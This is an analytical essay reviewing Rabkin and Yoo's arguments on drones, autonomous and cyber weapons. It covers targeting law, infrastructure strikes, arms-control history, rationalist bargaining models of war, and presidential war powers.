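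The United States has not joined the protocol, so the dispute is about customary law. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its study *Customary International Humanitarian Law* (2005), concluded that all states must limit attacks to military objectives, whether or not they have ratified the protocol. Rabkin and Yoo criticize the study's evidence. The study cites a 1938 speech by Neville Chamberlain as proof of Britain's view of bombing, although his successor, Winston Churchill, bombed German cities. It cites speeches by Saddam Hussein and Hafez al-Assad, who did not act on what they said. It also records declarations by Amnesty International, which is not a state. Lawyers for the State Department and the Pentagon also criticized the study's method in 2006, though they did not dispute the basic rule of distinction.

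The criticism of the method is fair, but the rule on civilian objects has better support than those speeches. The way a state defends its actions is evidence of what it accepts as law. Rabkin and Yoo complain that military lawyers "turned somersaults" to present strikes on Iraq and Serbia as attacks on military targets, but governments that believed they could lawfully bomb civilian objects would not have needed such arguments. The International Court of Justice reasoned the same way in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), holding that a state confirms a rule when it defends an apparent breach by claiming an exception. The Pentagon's 2015 manual also keeps the requirement that a target be a military objective, though it stretches that term to cover "war-sustaining" industry, such as oil exports that pay for an army.

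Rabkin and Yoo also cite a 2005 ruling by a claims commission at The Hague on Ethiopia's bombing of an Eritrean power plant. They quote the commission's view that few military advantages are clearer than effective pressure to end a war. This supports their view of the value of coercion, but the same passage refers to economic losses "from attacks against military objectives," and the commission had classified the plant as a military objective. The ruling therefore does not support attacks on purely civilian targets.

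Rabkin and Yoo had both resisted international rules long before they wrote about robots. In *Law Without Nations?*, Rabkin argued that constitutional government requires sovereign states, whose citizens can hold lawmakers to account. In *Taming Globalization* (2012), Yoo and the law professor Julian Ku argued that American courts should generally not enforce a treaty until Congress has implemented it, and that the president should take the lead in interpreting customary international law. *Striking Power* applies the same attitude to targeting. Perez even traces the book's enthusiasm for robots to an "intense animus for international law." A country can reasonably complain if others try to bind it to a treaty it rejected. But while sovereignty might leave the United States free to choose another rule, it is no reason to think that attacking civilian infrastructure is a good choice.

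### Power cuts in Serbia, Iraq and Ukraine

Rabkin and Yoo's favorite example is Kosovo. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days to stop it from driving ethnic Albanians out of the province. The Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, then withdrew his forces, although NATO had not launched a ground invasion. NATO estimated that the bombing killed about 500 civilians. Its aircraft struck bridges, broadcasting towers and power stations, and dropped graphite on Belgrade's electrical grid, temporarily shutting off the power. NATO said these strikes disrupted the Serbian military. Rabkin and Yoo think they were also meant to turn civilians against Milosevic, and that governments should "honestly admit" such aims.

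For evidence they quote Michael Short, the American general who ran the air campaign. He said that on the first night the power "should have gone off" and the main bridges around Belgrade should have fallen, so that the city's leading citizens would ask Milosevic why they were at war. But Short was describing the campaign he had wanted. NATO left Belgrade's power on for more than a month, so his words are better evidence of what he preferred than of what the alliance intended.

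The coercion may well have worked. Stephen Hosmer of the RAND Corporation concluded in a 2001 study that Milosevic gave in largely because of the bombing and his fear of worse to come. Other accounts give more weight to Russia's failure to back him and the prospect of a ground invasion. But attacks on infrastructure did not always spare lives. A strike on Serbia's state television headquarters killed 16 employees. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal recommended against investigating NATO, but it doubted that demoralizing the population could provide the concrete and direct military advantage that the law requires.

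Vitkowsky, who calls *Striking Power* "a fine and serious book," raises the most damaging objection to its rule. Rabkin and Yoo write that temporarily knocking out a capital's electricity would cause "inconvenience." He replies that it would almost inevitably kill people. Traffic lights would go dark, ambulances would arrive late, and hospital patients would be at risk. While he was writing, Texas hospitals were evacuating infants from intensive care before Hurricane Harvey, fearing their respirators would lose power.

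Iraq's experience suggests that he was right to worry. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition destroyed "virtually the entire Iraqi electric grid," according to a Pentagon report that Rabkin and Yoo quote. The coalition attacked the grid because Iraq could reroute civilian electricity to military sites. But water treatment plants and sewage pumps also ran on that electricity, and their failure helped spread disease. Alberto Ascherio and colleagues estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1992 that about 46,900 more young children than normal died between January and August 1991.

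That estimate covers the combined effects of the war and trade sanctions, and nobody knows exactly how many of the deaths the power cuts caused. Surveys taken after 2003 also found no huge, lasting rise in child mortality starting in 1991, though they do not rule out a brief one. Still, if the power cuts caused only one in twenty of the estimated deaths, they killed more than 2,300 children, over four times NATO's figure for all civilian deaths in the Kosovo campaign.

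Rabkin and Yoo could answer that the coalition used too much force. A few small drones might disable a grid for days instead of months, and their rule favors attacking infrastructure only when that is the less deadly choice. This is a fair reply, but it means their rule would justify far fewer attacks. A harmlessly short power cut may not make a government surrender, and one long enough to hurt the government will also hurt hospitals and waterworks.

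They also need to decide how to count people who die later from disease. Their test refers to all civilian losses, which should include these deaths. Yet in chapter 3 they defend the Allied food blockade of Germany in the First World War partly by arguing that its effects were "long-term, cumulative, and indirect" and left the German government time to organize relief. A commander who discounts indirect deaths in this way will underestimate the harm of the attacks that the rule encourages.

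Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power supply show how an adversary could use the rule. In March and June 2024, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over strikes on the grid that began in October 2022. They included Sergei Shoigu, who had been defense minister for most of the war, and Valery Gerasimov, chief of the general staff. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the men had directed attacks at civilian objects. They added that even where a power station might have been a military objective, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive.

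Under Rabkin and Yoo's proposal, directing an attack at a civilian object would no longer be a crime in itself. A Russian general could still be charged with causing excessive harm, but he could answer that he expected the loss of heat and power to make Ukraine surrender, which would have ended the war sooner and saved lives on both sides. A court could reject this defense if he knew that the power cuts would kill many people, or once the strikes had plainly failed. By June 2024 they had gone on for about twenty months without making Ukraine concede. But a court would find it harder to condemn the first strikes, when their failure was not yet obvious.

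Rabkin and Yoo can't easily respond that Russia was the aggressor and had no right to a quick victory, because in defending drones they insist that the justice of a war has no bearing on the lawful means of fighting it. In chapter 3, however, they write that how to fight "cannot be entirely separated" from why. That view would let them condemn Russia while excusing NATO, but it would weaken their reply to Alston, whom they accuse of confusing the two questions. Every government at war would also claim the looser rules for itself.

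### Cyber operations

A cyberattack seems to fit the infrastructure rule better than a bomb, since it can shut down a system without blowing anything up. Rabkin and Yoo point to Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges without directly injuring anyone. The *Tallinn Manual*, a nonbinding guide that academics and other experts prepared in Estonia under NATO's auspices, treats most of Additional Protocol I's targeting rules as customary law and applies them to cyber operations. According to Vitkowsky, Rabkin and Yoo reply that there has never been an acknowledged cyberwar, so there is almost no state practice from which customary law could develop.

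They have a point about the lack of practice, but the manual is less restrictive than this dispute suggests. It defines a cyberattack as an operation reasonably expected to injure people or damage objects. An operation that briefly blocks a bank's website does neither, so the rule against attacking civilian objects would not forbid it. The experts also left hard cases open. The Federalist Society's *Cyber, Robotic, and Space Weapons in International Conflict*, a second review by Vitkowsky, recounts that they could not agree on how to treat an operation that crashed a major stock exchange.

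Vitkowsky's larger worry in that review is that cyber weapons spread beyond their targets. Stuxnet and several later viruses did, so an operation that looks precise when it begins may do damage in countries outside the conflict. John Yoo's brother Christopher, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in his chapter *Cyber Espionage or Cyberwar?* (2015) that much of what people call cyberwar falls outside the law of war and is closer to espionage, which international law leaves mostly to each country's domestic law.

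### Do weapons bans fail?

Rabkin and Yoo oppose new treaties on robotic weapons partly because they think weapons treaties rarely work. A church council condemned the crossbow in 1139, and armies kept using it because it could pierce a knight's armor. In the 1930s the naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the people aboard to safety. A German submarine struck a British passenger liner without warning on the day Britain entered the Second World War, and the United States adopted unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan on the day of Pearl Harbor. Efforts to regulate aerial bombing also failed.

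Of these cases, only the submarine agreement is a treaty that collapsed in war. Governments never adopted the 1923 rules on bombing, so those rules cannot show that states break their promises. The crossbow decree came from a church, and no group of states had agreed to enforce it on one another.

Rabkin and Yoo concede that the ban on poison gas mostly worked. Armies used gas throughout the second half of the First World War, a 1925 treaty prohibited it, and the main powers in Europe did not use it against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Iraq committed serious violations in the 1980s, as did Syria later, even after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Yet most armies have given the weapon up, and in 2023 the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile. Rabkin and Yoo attribute this to the weapon's limited value. They argue that states keep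 a ban when using the weapon would leave neither side better off, or when each side fears retaliation.

The history of antipersonnel mines gives this theory some support. After the Ottawa Convention of 1997, open trade in the mines nearly stopped, and many countries destroyed their stocks. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which had accepted the ban when mines seemed unnecessary, decided in 2025 to leave the convention because they feared a Russian invasion and mines seemed useful again.

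The ban on blinding lasers is harder for Rabkin and Yoo to explain. In 1995, states adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely in battle, and the ban has largely held. Rabkin and Yoo maintain that states will not regulate a weapon until they have learned from experience what it does. One could reply that these lasers were never very valuable, but the theory risks becoming circular if the main evidence that a weapon has little value is that states agreed to give it up.

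On this theory, a ban on all autonomous weapons would probably fail because missile defenses such as Phalanx are too useful. A narrower ban on autonomous weapons that seek out and attack people in cities would require armies to give up much less. It could also preserve the human judgment that critics demand where civilians are most at risk.

Yoo's objection about verification applies even to a narrow ban. The same drone can wait for an operator's order or choose its own target, depending on its software, and an army could change the software after the inspectors had left. Investigators might not be able to tell who or what made the decision even if they had the wreckage. The 1925 gas treaty and the laser protocol had no inspectors, so states can uphold a ban without them. But investigators can identify a gas attack from the victims' injuries, whereas a missile leaves the same crater whether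 a computer or a person fired it. States might do better with rules on use whose compliance outsiders can partly check, such as limits on where an army may send these weapons, together with a duty to keep records of each attack.

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the laser protocol. The United States and Russia have both resisted a binding treaty, and either can block one there because the talks proceed by consensus.

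## Whether cheaper weapons make war more likely, and who decides to use them

Even robots that obeyed every rule of targeting could do harm if they made governments more willing to fight. Alston's complaint about killing without risk suggests this concern, and other critics have gone further. Christof Heyns, his successor as the United Nations expert on extrajudicial executions, feared that states with drones would be tempted into "low-intensity but drawn-out applications of force" with few limits on where or when. P. W. Singer of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, predicted that as unmanned systems spread, "we'll become more likely to use force." Asaro adds that such weapons make going to war politically easier.

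Rabkin and Yoo quote all these critics and reply that the means of fighting do not affect whether a war is justified, and that people, not machines, decide to go to war. They also argue that governments now avoid some wars they ought to fight, and that limited strikes help states settle a dispute before it becomes a large war.

### More strikes, fewer wars

Tanks, submarines, aircraft carriers and ballistic missiles all made it easier for their first owners to attack, and nobody considers them unlawful for that reason. Rabkin and Yoo conclude that military superiority is not a crime. This rebuts the claim that drones are illegal because they are cheap. But Singer and Asaro are predicting what governments will do, and the distinction between *jus ad bellum* and *jus in bello* cannot refute a prediction. Rabkin and Yoo even support the prediction when they write that NATO's ability to bomb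 Serbia from beyond the range of Serbian missiles "likely made the decision to intervene easier."

Rabkin and Yoo are right that people decide whether to go to war, and the figures for Pakistan give this some support. American drone strikes there fell steeply after peaking in 2010, to 24 in 2014, even though the Air Force was ordering more drones than crewed aircraft by then. President Obama was evidently responding to something besides the supply of drones. But leaders do respond to costs. Bush and Obama ordered hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan, but neither sent an army there.

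Rabkin and Yoo are not consistent about whether cheaper weapons make war more likely. The 2017 op-ed argued that robots would make war less likely. But in the book's preface, they write that if force becomes cheaper and more effective, "nations may turn to force more often to promote desirable ends." The two claims can be reconciled if states carry out more small attacks but fight fewer large wars, which is roughly what Rabkin and Yoo say in chapter 2. On that reading, they accept Singer's prediction and disagree only about whether it is bad. Yoo kept to this position in his 2024 Hoover Institution essay, where he wrote that the defenders of international order are not too quick to act, "but too hesitant."

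### Wars that ought to be fought

Rabkin and Yoo argue that countries intervene too little because peace is a public good, which benefits every country whether or not it helps pay for it. Each government therefore waits for another to act. Britain's navy suppressed the Atlantic slave trade largely at British expense, and few states have been so willing. Cheaper weapons would lower the cost of intervening, so a powerful country would do it more.

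Rabkin and Yoo's main example is Rwanda, where Hutus murdered nearly a million Tutsi civilians in 1994 while outside powers stood by. Fear of casualties did matter. Belgium withdrew its peacekeepers after Rwandan soldiers killed ten of them, and the United States had lost 18 soldiers in a battle in Somalia six months earlier. It is less clear that drones would have stopped the killing, because militiamen and neighbors did much of it with machetes, and a pilot watching a crowd on a screen would have struggled to tell the killers from their victims. Rabkin and Yoo also suggest disabling the radio stations that incited the massacres, which seems more practical.

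Rabkin and Yoo concede that air attacks cannot control territory. Perez calls their approach "grand strategy on the cheap," because a state that intervenes only from the air leaves the causes of the conflict in place. The 2011 intervention in Libya supports his criticism. Western air power helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, but no outside army stayed to keep order, and by 2014 the country was in another civil war.

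Yoo had already set out a general theory of preventive war in *Point of Attack* (2014). The United Nations Charter allows a state to use force only in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. Many lawyers hold that a state may also strike first, but only against an imminent attack. They take this test from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, demanded that Britain show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means." Yoo would instead judge a preventive war by its effect on global welfare, so a state could attack if it expected to prevent more harm than it caused.

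Rabkin and Yoo apply similar reasoning to nuclear weapons. The expected harm of an attack is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do, so even an unlikely nuclear attack may justify force long before it is imminent. They add that a state should use less force when the danger is less certain. Precise weapons suit this theory because interventions that use them do less harm, so the theory justifies more interventions.

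The theory is weak because it relies on governments to estimate the danger, and they often do so badly. Rabkin and Yoo say that Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was "undeniably in the world's best interests." But they also write that Saddam Hussein was on his way to a nuclear weapon by 1991. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the bombing led him to begin a larger, secret program. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over stocks of weapons that turned out not to exist.

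Surveillance drones might reveal a hidden factory, but they cannot show what a ruler intends or how he will react to being bombed. Armed drones reduce what an attacker loses if it is mistaken, so a government that decides for itself what is good for the world has less reason to check its evidence.

### How a cheaper war can be harder to avoid

Yoo's most ambitious claim is that small uses of force can prevent large wars. He argued for it in *Embracing the Machines: Rationalist War and New Weapons Technologies* (2017), which Bookforum's *War and new weapons technologies* lists under his name alone. The same theory appears in chapter 2 of *Striking Power*, his book with Rabkin.

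The theory comes from political scientists who treat war as a failure of bargaining. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon showed that under very broad conditions there is some settlement that two rational states would both prefer to fighting, because fighting is costly and risky. One reason they sometimes fight anyway, he argued, is that each side knows more than its opponent about its own strength and resolve, and has an incentive to exaggerate them. Another is that neither can be sure the other will keep a bargain.

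Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100 to each. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 20. A can expect 60 − 20 = 40 from war, so it should accept any settlement that gives it more than 40. B can expect 40 − 20 = 20, so it should accept any settlement that gives A less than 80. Every division that gives A between 40 and 80 is better for both sides than war.

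Now suppose robots cut the cost of war to 5 for each side. A expects 55 from fighting and B expects 35, so both sides will accept only divisions that give A between 55 and 65. The bargaining range has shrunk from 40 points to 10.

Lowering the cost of war doesn't prevent a deal if both sides know the odds, but it can if they disagree about them. Suppose A and B are disputing something worth 100. A is overconfident and puts its chance of winning at 0.75, while B correctly puts A's chance at 0.6. When war costs each side 20, A demands at least 55 and B will concede up to 80, so they can still make a deal. When war costs each side 5, A demands at least 70 and B will concede no more than 65, so they fight.

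In general, a deal is possible only if A's estimate of its own chances of winning exceeds B's estimate of A's chances by no more than the combined cost of war divided by the value of the prize. In the example, cheaper weapons lower that limit from 40 percentage points to 10. Yoo's argument therefore works only if the two sides learn enough about each other from limited strikes to make up for the lower limit.

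Yoo's one good answer would be that total losses are 10 in the less destructive war and 40 in the more destructive one, so expected losses would rise only if war became more than four times as likely. But this holds only if the war stays limited, and a war that begins with drones may escalate to more destructive weapons.

### Whether a cheap threat is believable

Rabkin and Yoo think limited strikes can supply the missing information. A state that disables an airport's radar shows what it can do and that it is willing to act. Its opponent can then back down before the dispute grows. They compare this to a ladder on which each extra rung gives both sides another chance to step off.

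But a threat is persuasive partly because it is expensive to make. A bluffing government will make a cheap gesture as readily as a government that means to fight, so other governments learn little from it. Rabkin and Yoo accept this principle, writing that "the more costly the signal, the more credible the information becomes."

A state is willing to fight if its probability of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds its cost of war. *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, by the political scientists Sterbenz and Trager (2019), applies this principle to drones and autonomous weapons. If a strong state has a 0.6 chance of winning a minor dispute over something worth 30, it expects to gain 18 by force. At a cost of 20, it would not attack, so its threats are empty. At a cost of 5, it would attack, and its weak opponent has good reason to believe the threat. Cheap weapons can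 therefore make threats credible against a country that cannot retaliate strongly.

The same arithmetic supports Singer, because the strong state now has reason to threaten force over disputes it would previously have left alone. Sterbenz and Trager also expect powerful states to rely more on their reputation for carrying out threats. This can lead to unwanted wars, because a state that has staked its reputation on a threat finds it harder to compromise.

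They find that cheap weapons do much less against an equal. Sending drones toward a nuclear power does not show that a government would accept the destruction of its own cities. The government would still need signals that put more at risk, such as tripwire forces, which are small units stationed where an enemy attack would kill some of them and pull their country into the war. This is a serious problem for Rabkin and Yoo, whose main claim is that the new weapons will reduce the risk of war between great powers. They also suggest that the United States use drones and cyberattacks to bargain with Russia and China.

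The historical examples in *Striking Power* also fail to show that great powers can signal resolve effectively with little risk or loss. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy sent ships to blockade Cuba and put American nuclear forces on high alert. In Korea, according to the book, the United States and China showed their resolve by accepting high casualties for two years after the front had settled.

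Some evidence supports Yoo. The political scientist Zegart (2014) argued that cheap signals sent with drones might coerce better than costly "boots on the ground." She later surveyed 259 foreign military officers and concluded that costly signals are less credible than theorists assume, partly because a state can sustain a drone campaign for a long time, while its public may soon tire of casualties. Sterbenz and Trager agree that a cheap war can make a threat believable, but the point is strongest where the target cannot drive the attacker's costs back up.

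In his Hoover essay, Yoo proposes coercing Iran with cyberattacks that paralyze its banks or stock market. Yet Rabkin and Yoo praise Stuxnet for its secrecy. The Iranians did not know for some time why their centrifuges were failing, and the United States never admitted its part, so neither side felt pressed to escalate. That secrecy may have been prudent, but an attack cannot demonstrate resolve if nobody knows it happened.

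### What limited strikes have achieved

Rabkin and Yoo say that the American bombing of Libya in 1986 forced Gaddafi to reduce his support for terrorism. But in December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people, and Libya later accepted responsibility. They also cite the 59 cruise missiles that President Trump fired at a Syrian air base in April 2017 after a chemical attack. A year later, according to international investigators, the Syrian air force dropped chlorine on the town of Douma. One can't tell from two cases how often such strikes deter attacks, since deterred attacks leave no record. Still, both targets were far weaker than the United States, and threats of such strikes ought to work best against weak targets.

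There is evidence for Yoo's view that robots make it easier for leaders to avoid escalation. In wargames run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike because, he said, killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But Lin-Greenberg's players were also more willing to send drones on missions, as the critics would expect.

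Later attacks on Iran provided a fuller test. Rabkin and Yoo imagined a case in which Iran's air defenses deterred Israel and the United States from attacking its nuclear sites until they could use drones, which put no pilots at risk. In June 2025 Israel disabled many of those defenses, partly with small drones launched from inside Iran, and American crews in B-2 bombers then struck three nuclear sites without losses. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed. Up to that point, events resembled the bargaining by limited force that Yoo describes, but they did not produce a lasting settlement. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale.

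### The president and Congress

If cheaper weapons make both good and bad interventions easier, it matters who chooses between them. Yoo would leave the choice largely to the president. He holds that the commander in chief may begin hostilities without asking Congress, a view that also underlay his Office of Legal Counsel opinion of September 2001. The Constitution gives Congress the power to "declare War," but Yoo argues that in the eighteenth century a declaration announced a legal relationship between nations rather than authorizing the start of fighting. He points out that another clause forbids the states to "engage in War" without Congress's consent, so the framers knew how to require consent when they wanted it. In his view, Congress can stop a war by refusing to fund it.

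Many constitutional scholars read the Declare War Clause as requiring a vote before the country goes to war. At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, delegates changed Congress's power from "make" war to "declare" war. According to James Madison's notes, this would leave the president able to repel sudden attacks. The president would have had little need for that exception if he could start any war he liked.

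The Constitution also lets Congress grant letters of marque and reprisal, which authorized private ships to seize foreign property and were a common way to use force short of full war. Yoo thinks this clause concerns only private raiders. His opponents take it as evidence that the framers wanted Congress to control limited hostilities too. In *Striking Power*, Rabkin and Yoo compare drone strikes to the "pacific reprisal" of the nineteenth century, in which navies shelled a port to extract a concession without going to war. If Congress controls reprisals, a drone strike's small scale does not justify leaving the decision to the president.

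The 2011 intervention in Libya tested Yoo's check in a case where using force put few American troops at risk. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into "hostilities" must generally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. The bombing began on March 19, and the deadline passed in May without congressional approval. Harold Koh, the State Department lawyer who had defended drone strikes a year earlier, told the Senate that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" because the mission, the means, the risk of escalation and the danger to American troops were all limited. Obama had accepted this argument against the advice of the Pentagon's top lawyer and the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel.

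On June 24 the House of Representatives voted 295 to 123 against authorizing the operation and 238 to 180 against a bill to restrict its funding. If the president needs congressional approval, the first vote should have ended American participation. Under Yoo's theory, that vote had no effect, because Congress would have had to pass a law cutting off the money, probably over a veto. The Pentagon had spent about $716 million by early June, which it could cover from its existing budget. Congress's control of funding is a real check on a war that needs $100 billion in new money, but a weak one on an operation the military can pay for from existing funds.

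Yoo did not need Koh's definition of "hostilities" to defend Obama's authority to intervene in Libya, because he considers the War Powers Resolution unconstitutional. The Trump administration did use it. In the fall of 2025, according to news reports, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel told Congress that the attacks on suspected drug boats were not "hostilities" either, because drones carried out most of them and the people on the boats could not endanger American forces. On this interpretation, the statute restrains a president less when he uses weapons that keep American forces safe. Rabkin and Yoo are right that people decide on war, but robots can allow a president to fight without Congress's agreement.

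Perez asks, "Will the irrelevance of mass forces make mass voters irrelevant too?" He recalls that free citizens rowed the warships of ancient Athens and so had a stake in the state they fought for. He argues that American wars have depended on citizen soldiers and broad public support, and fears that a government relying on machines and a small technical elite could do without both. He also complains that Congress already fails to police the president's use of force.

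His history needs some qualification. The United States ended conscription in 1973, so most voters had lost their personal stake in its wars long before armed drones appeared. The draft also had not kept the country out of Vietnam, though it helped turn the public against that war. Robots would further weaken a stake that is already small. But casualties among volunteers still make news and reduce support for presidents, and a drone campaign removes that pressure as well.

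Congress could restore part of the check by changing the statute. In 2021 Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders proposed defining "hostilities" to include lethal force the military uses remotely, but their bill did not pass. Yoo would object that such a law limits the president's freedom to act, but he has also argued that advance approval from Congress can sometimes strengthen the president's position in international bargaining. A leader who is bluffing has reason to avoid a public vote he might lose, so winning one is evidence of resolve that a cheap strike does not provide. When Obama asked Congress in 2013 to approve strikes on Syria, he found little support, and President Assad learned how reluctant Americans were to fight.
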